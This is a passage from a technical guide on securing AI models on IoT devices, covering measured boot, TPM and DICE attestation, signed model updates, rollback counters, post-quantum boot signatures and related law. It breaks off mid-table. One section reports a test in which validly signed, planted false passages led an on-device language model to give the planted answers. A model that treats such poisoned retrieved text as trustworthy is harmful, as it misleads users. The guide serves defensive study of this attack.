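Secure boot stops when a signature is wrong. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, records the hash where later software cannot erase it, and starts the next stage whatever the hash is. A device with measured boot alone will run an attacker's model, so someone has to read the record and act on it. The advantage is that measured boot does not disable a camera after a faulty update. A device can use both, refusing unsigned firmware and recording everything else.

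A TPM keeps the record in special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then computes

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ joins two values end to end. Suppose a Linux board with a TPM starts a language model, and the register starts as R<sub>0</sub>, which is 32 zero bytes:

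| Step | What the device hashes | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The boot image (m<sub>1</sub>) | R<sub>1</sub> = H(R<sub>0</sub> ‖ m<sub>1</sub>) |
| 2 | llama.cpp and its settings (m<sub>2</sub>) | R<sub>2</sub> = H(R<sub>1</sub> ‖ m<sub>2</sub>) |
| 3 | The model file (m<sub>3</sub>) | R<sub>3</sub> = H(R<sub>2</sub> ‖ m<sub>3</sub>) |

R<sub>3</sub> depends on all three hashes and on their order. If an attacker swaps the model, m<sub>3</sub> changes, and so does R<sub>3</sub>. Only a restart clears the register. The attacker cannot restore the approved value by submitting more measurements, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a chosen output.

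The TPM takes no measurements itself, so another component has to send it the values, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. That component must run before the software it measures, and nothing measures the first component to run. Device B's owner would have to add both the TPM and the measuring code. The code would naturally go in the signed boot image, which the Pi's secure boot already checks. Someone who borrows the board could try to reset the TPM over its exposed wires and send it the approved hashes while the board runs something else.

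### Quotes and sealed keys

The TPM reports its registers by signing their values together with a number that the verifier has just chosen. The signed result is called a quote. R<sub>3</sub> is a single hash and doesn't show which step went wrong, so the device also sends a log of m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub> and m<sub>3</sub>. The verifier repeats the three calculations from the log. If the result equals the signed R<sub>3</sub>, the log is genuine, and the verifier can compare each entry with the approved hash. The quote can be trusted only if the signing key is protected, and the EUCLEAK attack broke that protection on some Infineon chips.

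Sealing needs no verifier, so it suits a board with no network connection. The owner stores a secret in the TPM along with a set of register values, and the TPM releases the secret only while the registers hold those values. Device B's owner could seal the key that decrypts an encrypted model. The device cannot hash the decrypted weights before it has the key, so the owner can either seal the key to R<sub>2</sub>, or have step 3 hash the encrypted file and seal the key to R<sub>3</sub>. Once the program has the key, it should submit one more measurement so that later software cannot obtain the key again.

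Sealing a decryption key keeps the model secret but does little for its integrity, because an attacker can put their own unencrypted model on the card without the key. To protect integrity, the owner should seal something the device needs to do its job, such as the credential that lets it send commands to a lock. A board with a swapped model then starts but cannot open the door. Approved updates also change the registers, so the owner has to seal the secret again after each one.

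### DICE: a chain of secrets for small chips

*Asymmetric Attestation Protocol for Constrained IoT Devices* (Skartsilas, 2025), a thesis written with the PUF company Intrinsic ID, notes that a TPM costs too much for many small devices. Some schemes need no special hardware. Pioneer (2005), for example, makes the device compute a checksum and treats a slow answer as a sign of tampering. But this type of scheme works only if the device can communicate with nobody except the verifier, which rules out most connected devices.

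The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, needs little more than one secret per device that the boot code can read and then lock until the next reset. Bravi, Sisinni and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the TCG DICE Specification into the Keystone TEE Framework*, describe how each software layer gets its own secret:

s<sub>0</sub> = F(U, h<sub>0</sub>)

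s<sub>n</sub> = F(s<sub>n−1</sub>, h<sub>n</sub>)

U is the device's secret, h<sub>n</sub> is the hash of layer n and F is a one-way function such as SHA-256. Each layer hashes the next one and passes it the new secret but not its own, as in the PUF-based boot process that Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues built.

On Device A, U could be stored in the flash region that the chip hides after the boot code has finished with it. The boot code would hash the firmware to get s<sub>0</sub>, and the firmware would hash the classifier to get s<sub>1</sub>. Changing one weight would change s<sub>1</sub> and every key the device derives from it. Each layer also signs a certificate that contains the next layer's public key and hash. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer can therefore follow the certificates from the factory to the model, without registers or a log.

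The chain also helps after a break-in. If an attacker steals s<sub>0</sub> through a bug in the firmware, the owner can install a fixed version. The new firmware has a different hash and therefore a different secret, which the attacker cannot compute from the old one. This works as long as the boot code is sound.

Bravi and colleagues added DICE to Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors, and tested it on an FPGA board:

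| Operation | Keystone alone | With DICE and secure boot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 40.43 s | 41.92 s | 1.49 s (3.7%) |
| Creating an isolated program | 40.07 s | 40.21 s | 0.14 s (0.3%) |

Most of the increase in start-up time comes from a signature check, which plain Keystone lacks, so DICE itself adds less time than the figure in the table. In an emulator on a desktop processor, the time taken to reach the start of Keystone's core software increased by 12%. The paper describes the increase for creating a program as milliseconds, which doesn't fit a difference of 0.14 seconds, so the percentage is the safer figure. The percentage increase at start-up looks small because the board starts so slowly.

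Skartsilas built a DICE prototype on an STM32 microcontroller, from the same manufacturer as Device A, and used it to report to a server. The thesis omits the full source code because of Intrinsic ID's confidentiality rules, so others cannot easily repeat the measurements.

Both the TPM and DICE record what the device loaded. Bravi and colleagues state that repeated reports still describe the software as it was at load time, and leave detecting later changes to future work. If an attacker flips a bit in the weights an hour after start-up, the TPM register and the DICE-derived keys stay the same.

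### From challenge to decision

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It separates the device, the verifier that judges its report, and the relying party that acts on the judgement. One company or one server can fill the last two roles. A typical exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce.
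2. The device signs its measurements together with the nonce. The signed package is the evidence.
3. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate from the manufacturer, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the owner or manufacturer has approved.
5. The relying party receives the verdict and decides, for example, whether the lock should accept the camera's answers.

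The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. It proves that the device signed the report after the verifier asked, but the measurements can be much older. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of values that a device saves at start-up and signs later. A camera that has run for a month can therefore return a newly signed report containing a month-old hash of its weights. Measuring again on request fixes this. On Device A, hashing the classifier and signing the result would take roughly 0.3 seconds, provided the code runs in the Secure World.

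The architecture lets the device collect a signed verdict and show it to others, like a passport, or lets the relying party forward the evidence to the verifier, like an employer running a background check. The passport route suits a door lock because its small chip only has to check the verifier's signature, not interpret the camera's measurements. But a verdict can go out of date, so the lock should reject one that is more than, say, an hour old.

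A bad verdict alone does not stop a compromised device. One of the architecture's use cases is a timer in a protected part of the device that forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh, favourable results, so an attacker who blocks the reports triggers the restart. The architecture also covers devices built from several parts, in which each part measures itself and a lead part combines the reports. An accelerator card with its own memory needs this arrangement because, as Oesch and colleagues warn, measuring only the main processor reveals nothing about an attached accelerator.

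### Do the standards name AI models?

The IETF architecture mentions machine-learning models, but as secrets to protect. In its example, a manufacturer's server releases a model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device passes attestation. The document is informational, not a standard.

Two later documents are on the standards track. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a signed container for statements about a device. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component* (Frost, Fossati and colleagues, July 2026) adds a format for individual measurements. Each entry has a name and either a hash or the raw value, and it can also give a version and identify who signed the component. The examples are firmware, software loaded at start-up, files and processor registers. A model file fits the format unchanged, so Device B's owner could report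 "qwen2.5-3b" with its version and SHA-256 hash today. The standard does not require this, and a token that omits the model is still valid.

Several people have proposed formats specifically for AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes fields for AI models, which the token standard lacks. These include one hash for the weights and architecture and another for the computation graph. A device with several models would report each separately. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties a model's identity to hashes of one input and one output. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) is meant to let an AI agent prove that it runs an authorised model without exposing sensitive data.

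All three are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and the versions cited here were due to expire between August and October 2026. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a list from April 2026, describes 13 drafts adopted by the responsible working group, and none of the descriptions mentions AI models. The common format for reference values was also still a draft. A vendor that advertises "standards-based model attestation" therefore probably uses a standard container with its own fields inside, and a buyer should ask which fields hold the model's hash.

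### Proof of execution

Plain attestation covers only the installed software, so a compromised camera can truthfully report the approved classifier's hash and still send the lock a made-up result. A proof of execution covers the code and the output together, so the lock can check that the approved classifier produced the result.

*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) introduced the idea for simple microcontrollers, in a design now known as APEX. It adds a small circuit that controls a one-bit flag. According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), the flag is 1 only under these conditions:

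- The code ran from its first instruction to its last without interruption.
- Nobody changed the code or its output between the run and the measurement.
- No other software or hardware component wrote to the working memory during the run.

The device then measures the flag, the code and the output in one step. If the flag is 0, the verifier rejects the output. The 2019 paper demonstrated this with a fire sensor, whose program reads the temperature and humidity itself and writes the reading to the protected output area.

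VECODI, by Kiri and colleagues, provides a similar guarantee on Device A without a special circuit and takes about 230 milliseconds per signed proof. Device B has no equivalent because its Secure World cannot protect a running program from Linux.

| Event | Does a report of installed software reveal it? | Does a proof of execution reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker swaps the model before start-up | Yes | Yes |
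| Malicious software invents an answer | No | Yes |
| An input exploits a bug in the inference code | No | No |
| A laser changes weights as the processor reads them | No | No |
| Someone holds a photograph in front of the camera | No | No |

The third row follows from APEX's assumption that the code is free of bugs. As *Tiny-CFA* (2020) explains, this means APEX by default gives no protection against an attacker who diverts the program while it runs. *Tiny-CFA* adds control-flow attestation, which lets the verifier check the path the program took as well as its start and end. Kiri and colleagues also leave the correctness of the inference code to the model's provider, and acknowledge that a flaw in it would undermine the result.

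The camera raises further problems. The proven code has to configure the sensor as well as read it, because otherwise the ordinary software could set the exposure so low that every picture is black. In the demonstration by Kiri and colleagues, the images reach the board over a serial cable. Anyone who can unplug that cable can connect a laptop that sends pictures of an empty corridor, and the board will produce a valid proof for each one. The verifier never sees the pictures, so it cannot detect the substitution. Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model.

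An old proof still has a valid signature, so it can be replayed. VECODI's proofs include a counter, but the verifier can use it to detect a replay only if it gets the current value from a trusted source, such as the model's provider. A lock that doesn't keep track of the counter could accept yesterday's proof that the right person was at the door.

### When a hash stops identifying the model

Reports and proofs identify a model by its hash, which works only if the device measures the same bytes that were approved. Converting a model changes its hash, so Qwen2.5-3B has one hash in its published form and another in the compressed form on Device B. Rearranging the weights in memory for faster arithmetic changes the bytes again, although the model gives practically the same answers.

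If a conversion always produces the same bytes, the owner can run it once, test the result and approve the new hash. If the output depends on the processor, the owner has to approve one hash for each type of chip. Messous and colleagues specify a hash over a "canonical serialization", meaning an agreed order and format for the numbers, but their definition of the hash doesn't include that order and format. Two tools could therefore report different hashes for identical weights.

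Random changes to the weights are harder to handle. Oesch and colleagues discuss devices that alter their weights at every start, or at every inference, to make it harder to extract the model by measuring power consumption. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For an input of 2, it contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. Doubling the first weight and halving the second gives 2 × 6 × 0.25, which is also 3. The output is the same but the hash is different, so a verifier cannot tell this change from a swapped model by comparing hashes.

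Oesch and colleagues conclude that the verifier would have to approve both the original model and the code that transforms it, and they regard a working combination as an open research problem. DICE partly solves this, since a device can derive its key from the hashes of the original file and the transforming code. The verifier then trusts that the code transformed the model correctly and never checks the weights in use. The transformed model is also exactly equivalent to the original only in theory. Rounding in compressed models can change the answers slightly, and the transformation does not work for some common types of neuron.

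A matching model hash does not prove matching behaviour. On Device B, editing the prompt can change the model's behaviour without changing its hash. The simplest way to cover the prompt and settings in the attestation report is to measure the signed manifest that lists them, after the device has checked every file against it.

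## Keeping models and keys current across many devices

Whenever a model changes, somebody has to update both the devices and the verifier's list of approved hashes. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi favour PUFs and hybrid designs for large fleets, but that advice is hard to judge without counting the work. An owner must enrol each device once, sign and deliver each new model version, and make repairs when a key leaks or a board breaks. The choice of key storage affects enrolment and repairs but hardly changes the work of releasing a new model version.

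### Enrolling 100,000 devices

Arm describes how a factory prepares a blank board so that the owner's systems can trust it. The factory first tests the board with diagnostic software, which is signed by a different authority from the production software. It then writes the production keys, locks them, closes the debug port, switches on secure boot and removes the test software. The owner can then register the device with the service that manages the fleet.

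A device that only checks signatures is the simplest to enrol. Every board gets the same hash of the owner's public key, so the factory has no secrets to record or protect. If each device needs its own secret, the factory also has to create a key on each board, sign a certificate for it and record which board holds which key.

The table shows the costs for this second case, assuming that a workstation and its operator cost $36 an hour, or one cent a second, and that each board needs 10 seconds of handling. Both are round figures that an owner should replace with their own. The secure element prices come from a rough estimate in *Advanced Hardware Security on Embedded Processors*. The SRAM PUF row adds 25 power cycles to find unstable cells, with a one-second pause each time.

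| Key storage | Parts per device | Workstation time per device | Cost for 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | None | 10 s | $10,000 |
| Secure element | $0.50 to $2.00 | 10 s | $60,000 to $210,000 |
| SRAM PUF | None | 35 s | $35,000 |
| Ring-oscillator PUF, one device at a time | None | 29 min | About $1.75 million |
| Ring-oscillator PUF, 1,000 at a time | None | About 12 s | About $12,000, plus 1,000 test sockets |

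The 29-minute figure comes from the design by Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues. The cost of a PUF depends mostly on how the factory organises enrolment. A PUF costs more than the cheapest secure element once it needs over 50 seconds more workstation time per board.

The table leaves out the key server, security evaluation and any licence fee for a commercial PUF. At this scale, a PSA Level 3 evaluation would add $1 to $5 per device.

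### Signing and delivering a new model

One signature covers the whole fleet, but delivery costs grow with the number of devices. Sending a new classifier to 100,000 copies of Device A takes 7.6 GB of traffic, and sending a new language model to 100,000 copies of Device B takes 193 TB. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, the classifier update costs 38 cents and the language model update about $9,700. If the boards have no network connection, someone has to visit each one. Ten minutes per board at the same hourly rate comes to $600,000 per version before travel, nearly three times the highest enrolment cost for secure elements.

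A signed manifest tells each device what it is receiving. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, in *RFC 9124*, an information document from the IETF, match each field of a firmware manifest to the attacks it prevents:

- A sequence number stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version.
- Vendor and device-class identifiers stop a valid update for one product from being accepted by another.
- The hash and size of the file reveal changes to it.
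- The storage location and file format stop the device from writing the file to the wrong place or misreading it.

All of these fields also work for models. An owner with two types of camera should give them different class identifiers if their classifiers expect different images, because a signature check alone would not stop one type from installing the other's model.

A manifest does not protect a model that an attacker alters before the owner signs it. Moran and colleagues also describe an attacker who takes over an internet-connected signing server and uses it to sign manifests. This can happen even if a hardware security module protects the key, because the attacker does not need to copy it.

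*CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) requires the device to verify the signature before it interprets the rest of the manifest, because the code that reads the manifest could contain a bug. The device then checks that the update is meant for it, fetches the file, installs it and verifies the result. A power cut during the update must not leave the device unusable, so devices usually keep the old version until the new one works. Both reference devices have room for two copies of their model.

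*Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) adds optional conditions, such as a minimum battery level or a range of versions for another component. A classifier's manifest could require firmware version 1.2 or later, but earlier than 2.0. A device must reject the whole manifest if it contains a condition the device does not support, so the owner has to update the manifest software across the fleet before using that condition. Both specifications were still drafts in mid-2026.

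### Version counters

To prevent rollback, the device stores the lowest version number it will accept and rejects anything below it. Device A can protect this number by keeping it in flash that only the Secure World can write. On Device B, restoring an old copy of the card would also restore the old number, so the number belongs in OTP or an added TPM.

A simple OTP counter uses up one bit each time it is raised, so a 64-bit counter would last 64 weeks if the owner raised it with every weekly model. It makes more sense to raise it only when an old version has become dangerous.

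Arm describes two policies for raising the counter. The device can raise it automatically once a newer version has passed all start-up checks, which quickly blocks the old version but also prevents the owner from going back to it. This is a serious drawback for models, because a new classifier can load correctly and still turn out days later to recognise fewer people. Alternatively, the device can wait for an authenticated command from the owner's management service. This allows a trial period, but the old version stays installable for longer, and an attacker can prolong this by blocking the command. Under either policy, the counter must never exceed the version of the newest image on the device, or the device will refuse to start.

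### Expiry without a reliable clock

A counter does not stop an attacker from installing an outdated, flawed model on a device that has missed several updates. Suppose a camera runs version 3, the latest is version 9, and version 5 has a known flaw. An attacker can send the camera version 5, and the camera will accept it because it has a valid signature and a higher number than the installed version.

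An expiry date in the manifest prevents this if the device knows the current date. *RFC 9124* (Moran et al.) calls for a clock that never runs backwards, even across power cuts, or an authenticated time source that is accurate within known limits. Many small devices have neither. If an attacker can set the clock back, the device will accept an expired update as current.

How a device can check that its model is current depends on who the attacker is. A phone app can show the expiry date and ask the user to confirm, which works against an attacker on the network. If the user may be the attacker, the device needs to check the version with a trusted server, so it cannot stay offline. The final release for a product should have no expiry date, because no later update will replace it.

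### Nine attacks on a signed package

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested updates on Device B with a signed knowledge pack containing 950 passages from 28 articles, a search index and a manifest of SHA-256 hashes. The simple verifier accepted a signature from any key it trusted, provided the hashes matched. The stricter one accepted only a signature from the key named in the manifest, and only if that key had not been revoked. It also checked the sequence number, the expiry date and whether the pack was compatible with the device's embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching.

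| Package | Signature and hashes only | All checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer package | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older package | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired package | Accepted | Rejected |
| Package for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
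| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Planted false passages, validly signed | Accepted | Accepted |

The stricter verifier took a median of 4.55 milliseconds on the valid package, compared with 4.53 for the simple one, so speed is no reason to leave out the extra checks.

The package that named the wrong key exposed a bug in the team's first version, which tried every trusted key on the signature but checked revocation only for the key named in the manifest. An attacker could therefore sign a package with a revoked key, name the current key in the manifest and pass the check. The team found the mistake during review, fixed it and repeated all the tests. Buyers should ask vendors whether they have run the same test.

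For the last row, the team planted five false passages for each of the 30 questions. The model then gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. Checks that compared each answer with the retrieved passages stopped only one of those 14 answers, because the planted passages supported them.

The checks on version, expiry, key and compatibility read only the manifest, so they should work equally well for weights. The compatibility field would list the required firmware or llama.cpp version instead of an embedding model. The timing results do not apply to weights, because the package was small and already in memory, whereas Device B has to read its model from the card. The poisoning figures do not apply either, since planting passages is a different attack from altering weights. A sabotaged model is probably harder to spot before signing,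 because a reviewer can read passages but not weights.

The experiment used one board. It did not test its assumptions that an attacker could not reset the stored sequence number, that updates to the list of trusted keys were genuine, and that a power cut would not corrupt the stored state. The first assumption fails on Device B if the number is stored on the card. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that develops software in this area.

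### Withdrawing a key and replacing a device

If an attacker steals the key that signs models, every device must stop trusting it. A device with a single key hash in OTP memory cannot do that, because the hash is permanent. If the factory stores a backup key's hash in a second slot, the device can switch keys once. It is more flexible to keep the permanent key offline and use it only to authorise working keys, which sign the models. *RFC 9124* supports this with a delegation chain.

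To withdraw a working key, the owner authorises a new one, signs the current model with it, delivers both and only then revokes the old key. Revoking first could leave devices with no model they will accept. If the old key was stolen, disconnected devices keep trusting it until they receive the revocation. The thief can also sign a model with the highest possible sequence number, and a device that accepts it would then reject every genuine update as too old. The offline key therefore needs the authority to reset the sequence counter as well as revoke the working key.

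A key unique to one device is easier to withdraw than a shared key, because the owner only has to remove that device from the verifier's list of accepted devices. If 100,000 devices share a fused secret key, one theft may force the owner to replace every board. At ten minutes per visit, the labour alone would cost $600,000, while sharing the key saves only a few seconds per device at enrolment.

A broken board needs a replacement with a new identity, however it stores its key. When a board still works but its key is no longer safe, a secure element that can generate new keys or a PUF that binds a random secret can be enrolled again, while a fused key usually means replacing the chip. PUFs also lead to a few support calls when a key fails to regenerate, though restarting the device would probably fix most of these failures.

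Arm also requires devices to make their secrets permanently inaccessible at the end of their life, and recommends revoking a device's identity even after a factory reset. Otherwise someone could buy an old camera and use it to send genuine-looking reports to the previous owner's systems.

### Post-quantum signatures and permanent boot code

A large enough quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most secure boot relies on. Nobody knows when one will exist, but the risk is greater for products that stay in use longer, and many IoT devices stay in use for 10 to 20 years.

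The boot ROM limits changes to the signature algorithm because it contains code for only particular algorithms. The key data in OTP does not prevent a change, since it is only a hash of the key, but OTP settings can only select among the algorithms in the ROM. On the ESP32-H2 microcontroller, according to Espressif's *Secure Boot V2*, the choice is between RSA and elliptic-curve signatures.

The US standards body NIST has approved several replacements. ML-DSA relies on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS and SLH-DSA rely only on hash functions. The sizes and times below come from different chips and software, so the times are only a rough guide.

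| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 10.6 ms on the RP2350 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 44.0 ms on the RP2040 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 72.2 ms on the RP2040 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 120.2 ms on the RP2040 |
| LMS, for about a million signatures | 60 bytes | 1,776 bytes | Not reported |
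| SLH-DSA | 32 to 64 bytes | 7.8 to 49.8 KB | 9.3 ms on OpenTitan, smallest size |

The RP2040 times, for unoptimised code on a 125 MHz chip, are from *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam, 2026). The ML-DSA-65 sizes are also in *Zirah* (2026), which describes a post-quantum signing device, and the range of SLH-DSA signature sizes is from *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026).

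Chhetri and colleagues found that their chip needs about twice as many processor cycles as a Cortex-M4. If Device A performs like a Cortex-M4, an ML-DSA-65 check would take about 41 milliseconds, and checking the whole classifier would take 87 milliseconds instead of 60. Neither the added time nor the 1% of Device A's flash that the key and signature would occupy together is a serious burden.

Memory can be a bigger problem on cheaper chips. According to the 2026 review, post-quantum cryptography could force manufacturers to replace a $0.50 microcontroller with a $2.00 one, adding $150,000 to the cost of 100,000 devices. That may be too pessimistic for a device that only checks signatures. In *wolfBoot Now Supports the NXP Kinetis KL26 with Post-Quantum LMS Signatures*, wolfSSL reports secure boot on a chip with 16 KB of working memory. Checking an LMS signature used at most 5.7 KB of that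 memory, compared with 7.7 KB for an elliptic-curve signature, and the bootloader code took up 14.9 KB instead of 24.3 KB.

LMS is difficult to manage on the owner's side. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and using a key twice can let an attacker forge signatures. At one release a week, a million signatures would last about 20,000 years, but restoring the signing server from an old backup could cause it to reuse a key. In *Q Safe Secure Boot*, slides prepared for the cryptography company PQShield, Poschmann reports that no practical hardware security module supports LMS, although signing firmware requires such a module.

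Existing chips can adopt new signature types only in software that runs after the ROM code. Espressif's *Hybrid Secure Boot with Post-Quantum Verification on ESP32-Class Targets* (2026) describes a prototype in which the bootloader checks an ML-DSA-65 signature and then an elliptic-curve one, and starts the application only if both are valid. The ML-DSA-65 check took about 68 milliseconds, and the elliptic-curve check took about 7 with hardware acceleration. The signatures occupy 12 KB of flash, and verification needs 72 KB of temporary memory. The ROM still verifies the bootloader with the older type of signature, so an attacker with a quantum computer who can write to the flash could forge a bootloader that skips the new check.

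Some newer chips have the new algorithm in ROM. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* reports that this open-source security chip has had a complete version of SLH-DSA in ROM since its first samples. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan* reports that in early tests an SLH-DSA check took about three times as long as an elliptic-curve check, so the developers considered an OTP setting to switch it on only for customers who want it. A buyer of a long-lived product should ask for such an option, since no update can add the algorithm to ROM later.

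Permanent boot code can also fail in ways that don't involve a quantum computer. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) describes a flaw in the elliptic-curve secure boot of several chips and lists the affected revisions of each. The flaw does not affect the signature check that applications use for updates over the network.

An owner can still protect the model itself without replacing the chip, because updatable firmware can check a post-quantum signature on each new model. SUIT manifests can carry both the old and the post-quantum signatures during the switch. On later boots, Device A could rely on the hash stored in its Secure World, because known quantum attacks do not make it practical to forge a matching file.

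### Legal duties

Laws on connected products now cover some of this work, but none of those below requires a particular trust anchor. The dates for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act come from the text adopted in 2024.

| Rule | Duty relevant to models and devices | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| UK product security rules | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws and a published minimum period for security updates | 29 April 2024 |
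| EU radio equipment rules | Internet-connected radio products must protect networks, personal data and, if they handle payments, against fraud | 1 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Products must protect stored data, programs and settings from unauthorised changes and receive security updates | 11 December 2027 |
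| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act dates given here are the revised ones, which Feretzakis and Papaspyridis take from the amending regulation of July 2026. Because those dates changed, a manufacturer should check the current text of each law before relying on any date here. The Act's cybersecurity duty is the closest to model integrity, because it covers attempts to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, but it applies only to high-risk systems. A camera that identifies people at a distance may be high-risk, while a lock that only confirms a claimed identity generally is not.

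The Cyber Resilience Act requires stored data and settings to be protected against unauthorised changes, which should include weights and prompts even if the system is not high-risk. It also requires manufacturers to support a product for at least five years, unless its expected period of use is shorter. Monthly security releases over five years would use 60 of the 64 steps in a 64-bit OTP version counter.

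US federal systems must move to the post-quantum standards by 2035, according to Chhetri and colleagues. Some devices built with chips chosen today will still be running then, so a supplier to the US government needs to know which signatures a chip's boot ROM can check before choosing it.

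## Reading published comparisons, and rebuilding one for two devices

An owner choosing a device will probably start from a published table that compares trust anchors, and then has to decide how far to believe it. Most of these tables use grades such as "strong" and "medium", and the same grade can mean different things in different rows.

### Five trust anchors, graded in words

Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi's April 2026 survey is mainly about PUFs, but it also compares five ways to protect AI models on IoT devices. Its introduction lists six criteria: the type of anchor, how it stores keys, how well it scales to large fleets, whether it suits devices with few resources, how well it supports model integrity, and its overhead and limitations. The table below gives their ratings in slightly simplified wording.

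| Approach | Key storage | Scalability | Suitability for IoT | Support for model integrity | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM with boot measurements | Secure permanent memory | Medium | Limited for very small devices | Strong, through measurement and attestation | Cost, power, integration |
| Silicon PUF | Not stored, generated on demand | High | Excellent | Moderate to strong, through key binding and authentication | Sensitive to its environment |
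| FPGA ring-oscillator PUF | Not stored | Medium to high | Good for devices with an FPGA | Strong, "ML-resistant identity" | Uses FPGA resources |
| Container-based hybrid | Protected by a TEE | High | Good for edge and cloud | Strong, through runtime and model binding | Complexity |
| Software only | Memory or disk | High | Poor | Weak | Easy to bypass |

A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same operating system. The hybrid combines a TPM's boot measurements with features of the running container and stores the result in a TEE. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi call this a "container-oriented PUF", although neither input is a manufacturing difference between chips.

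The paper concludes that PUF-based and hybrid anchors offer a promising balance for large fleets, and that software-only protection is insufficient where attackers can reach the device. The second conclusion is sound, because an attacker who can change the model file on Device B can also change an ordinary script that checks it. The table is also right that a TPM is expensive for a very small device and that a thief who copies the flash does not get a PUF's key. The surrounding text describes a workable design, in which the inference program runs only if the model's hash matches a value tied to TPM registers or a PUF-derived key.

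The survey's conclusion weakens its table. It lists poor integration between PUF-based anchors and AI integrity checks as an open research gap. It also notes that earlier PUF studies are hard to compare because they use different threat models and inconsistent metrics.

### What the grades rest on

None of the five rows includes a measurement or a source, and Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi do not define the grades. "High" scalability could refer to the price per device, the time to enrol each one, or the load on a server, and a design can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the ring-oscillator design by Sisinni and colleagues needs no extra chip but took 29 minutes per device to enrol.

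In the hybrid row, scalability is "high", even though the hybrid contains a TPM and a TPM alone is graded "medium". Adding containers cannot make the TPM cheaper, so the two grades must refer to different kinds of scaling.

The favourable verdict on PUFs comes mostly from the deployment columns. Suppose a reader scores scalability as 2 for medium and 3 for high, suitability from 1 for poor to 4 for excellent, and integrity from 1 for weak to 3 for strong, with halves for grades in between. The silicon PUF then totals 9.5, the hybrid 9, the FPGA PUF 8.5, the TPM 7 and software 5, which matches the survey's conclusion. On model integrity alone, the silicon PUF comes fourth of five, and if integrity counts three times, the hybrid comes first. These totals don't mean much, because the grades are not really numbers, but they show that "balance" depends on unstated weights.

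The table also doesn't specify the attacker. Elsewhere, the survey sorts 20 attacks on IoT systems into four layers, from side-channel attacks to ransomware, but it omits model replacement and rollback and doesn't link the attacks to the five anchors. A PUF key is useful against someone who copies the flash, but much less useful against malicious software that can call the code using the key. A single grade of "moderate to strong" doesn't distinguish these cases.

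The survey's comparison has no rows for secure boot or TEEs. The survey describes earlier work on a secure bootloader that blocks altered firmware and rollback, and on a chip whose chain of trust starts in fuses, but the comparison includes neither. A TEE appears only as the place where the hybrid's secrets are stored. Readers therefore can't look up the Secure World lock that suits Device A, or the signed boot image and hash tree that suit Device B.

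The least justified entry is the FPGA PUF's "strong" rating for model integrity, which is based on the device having an identity that machine learning cannot predict. A camera with a perfect PUF can prove to its server that it is the genuine device while running an attacker's classifier.

The "strong" rating is doubtful even for identity. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi cite a 2025 study that found electromagnetic leakage in ring-oscillator PUFs. They also write that designers have limited control over where an FPGA places its circuits, which can make PUF responses less reproducible. In a separate table of PUF types, they rate FPGA-based PUFs "medium" for IoT and SRAM PUFs "high".

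### What other comparisons measure

Five other publications could help the same reader. They are more careful in some respects, but only one is about protecting models in general.

| Comparison | What it compares | Same board and conditions? | Is the attacker stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi | Five kinds of trust anchor | No measurements | Not in the table |
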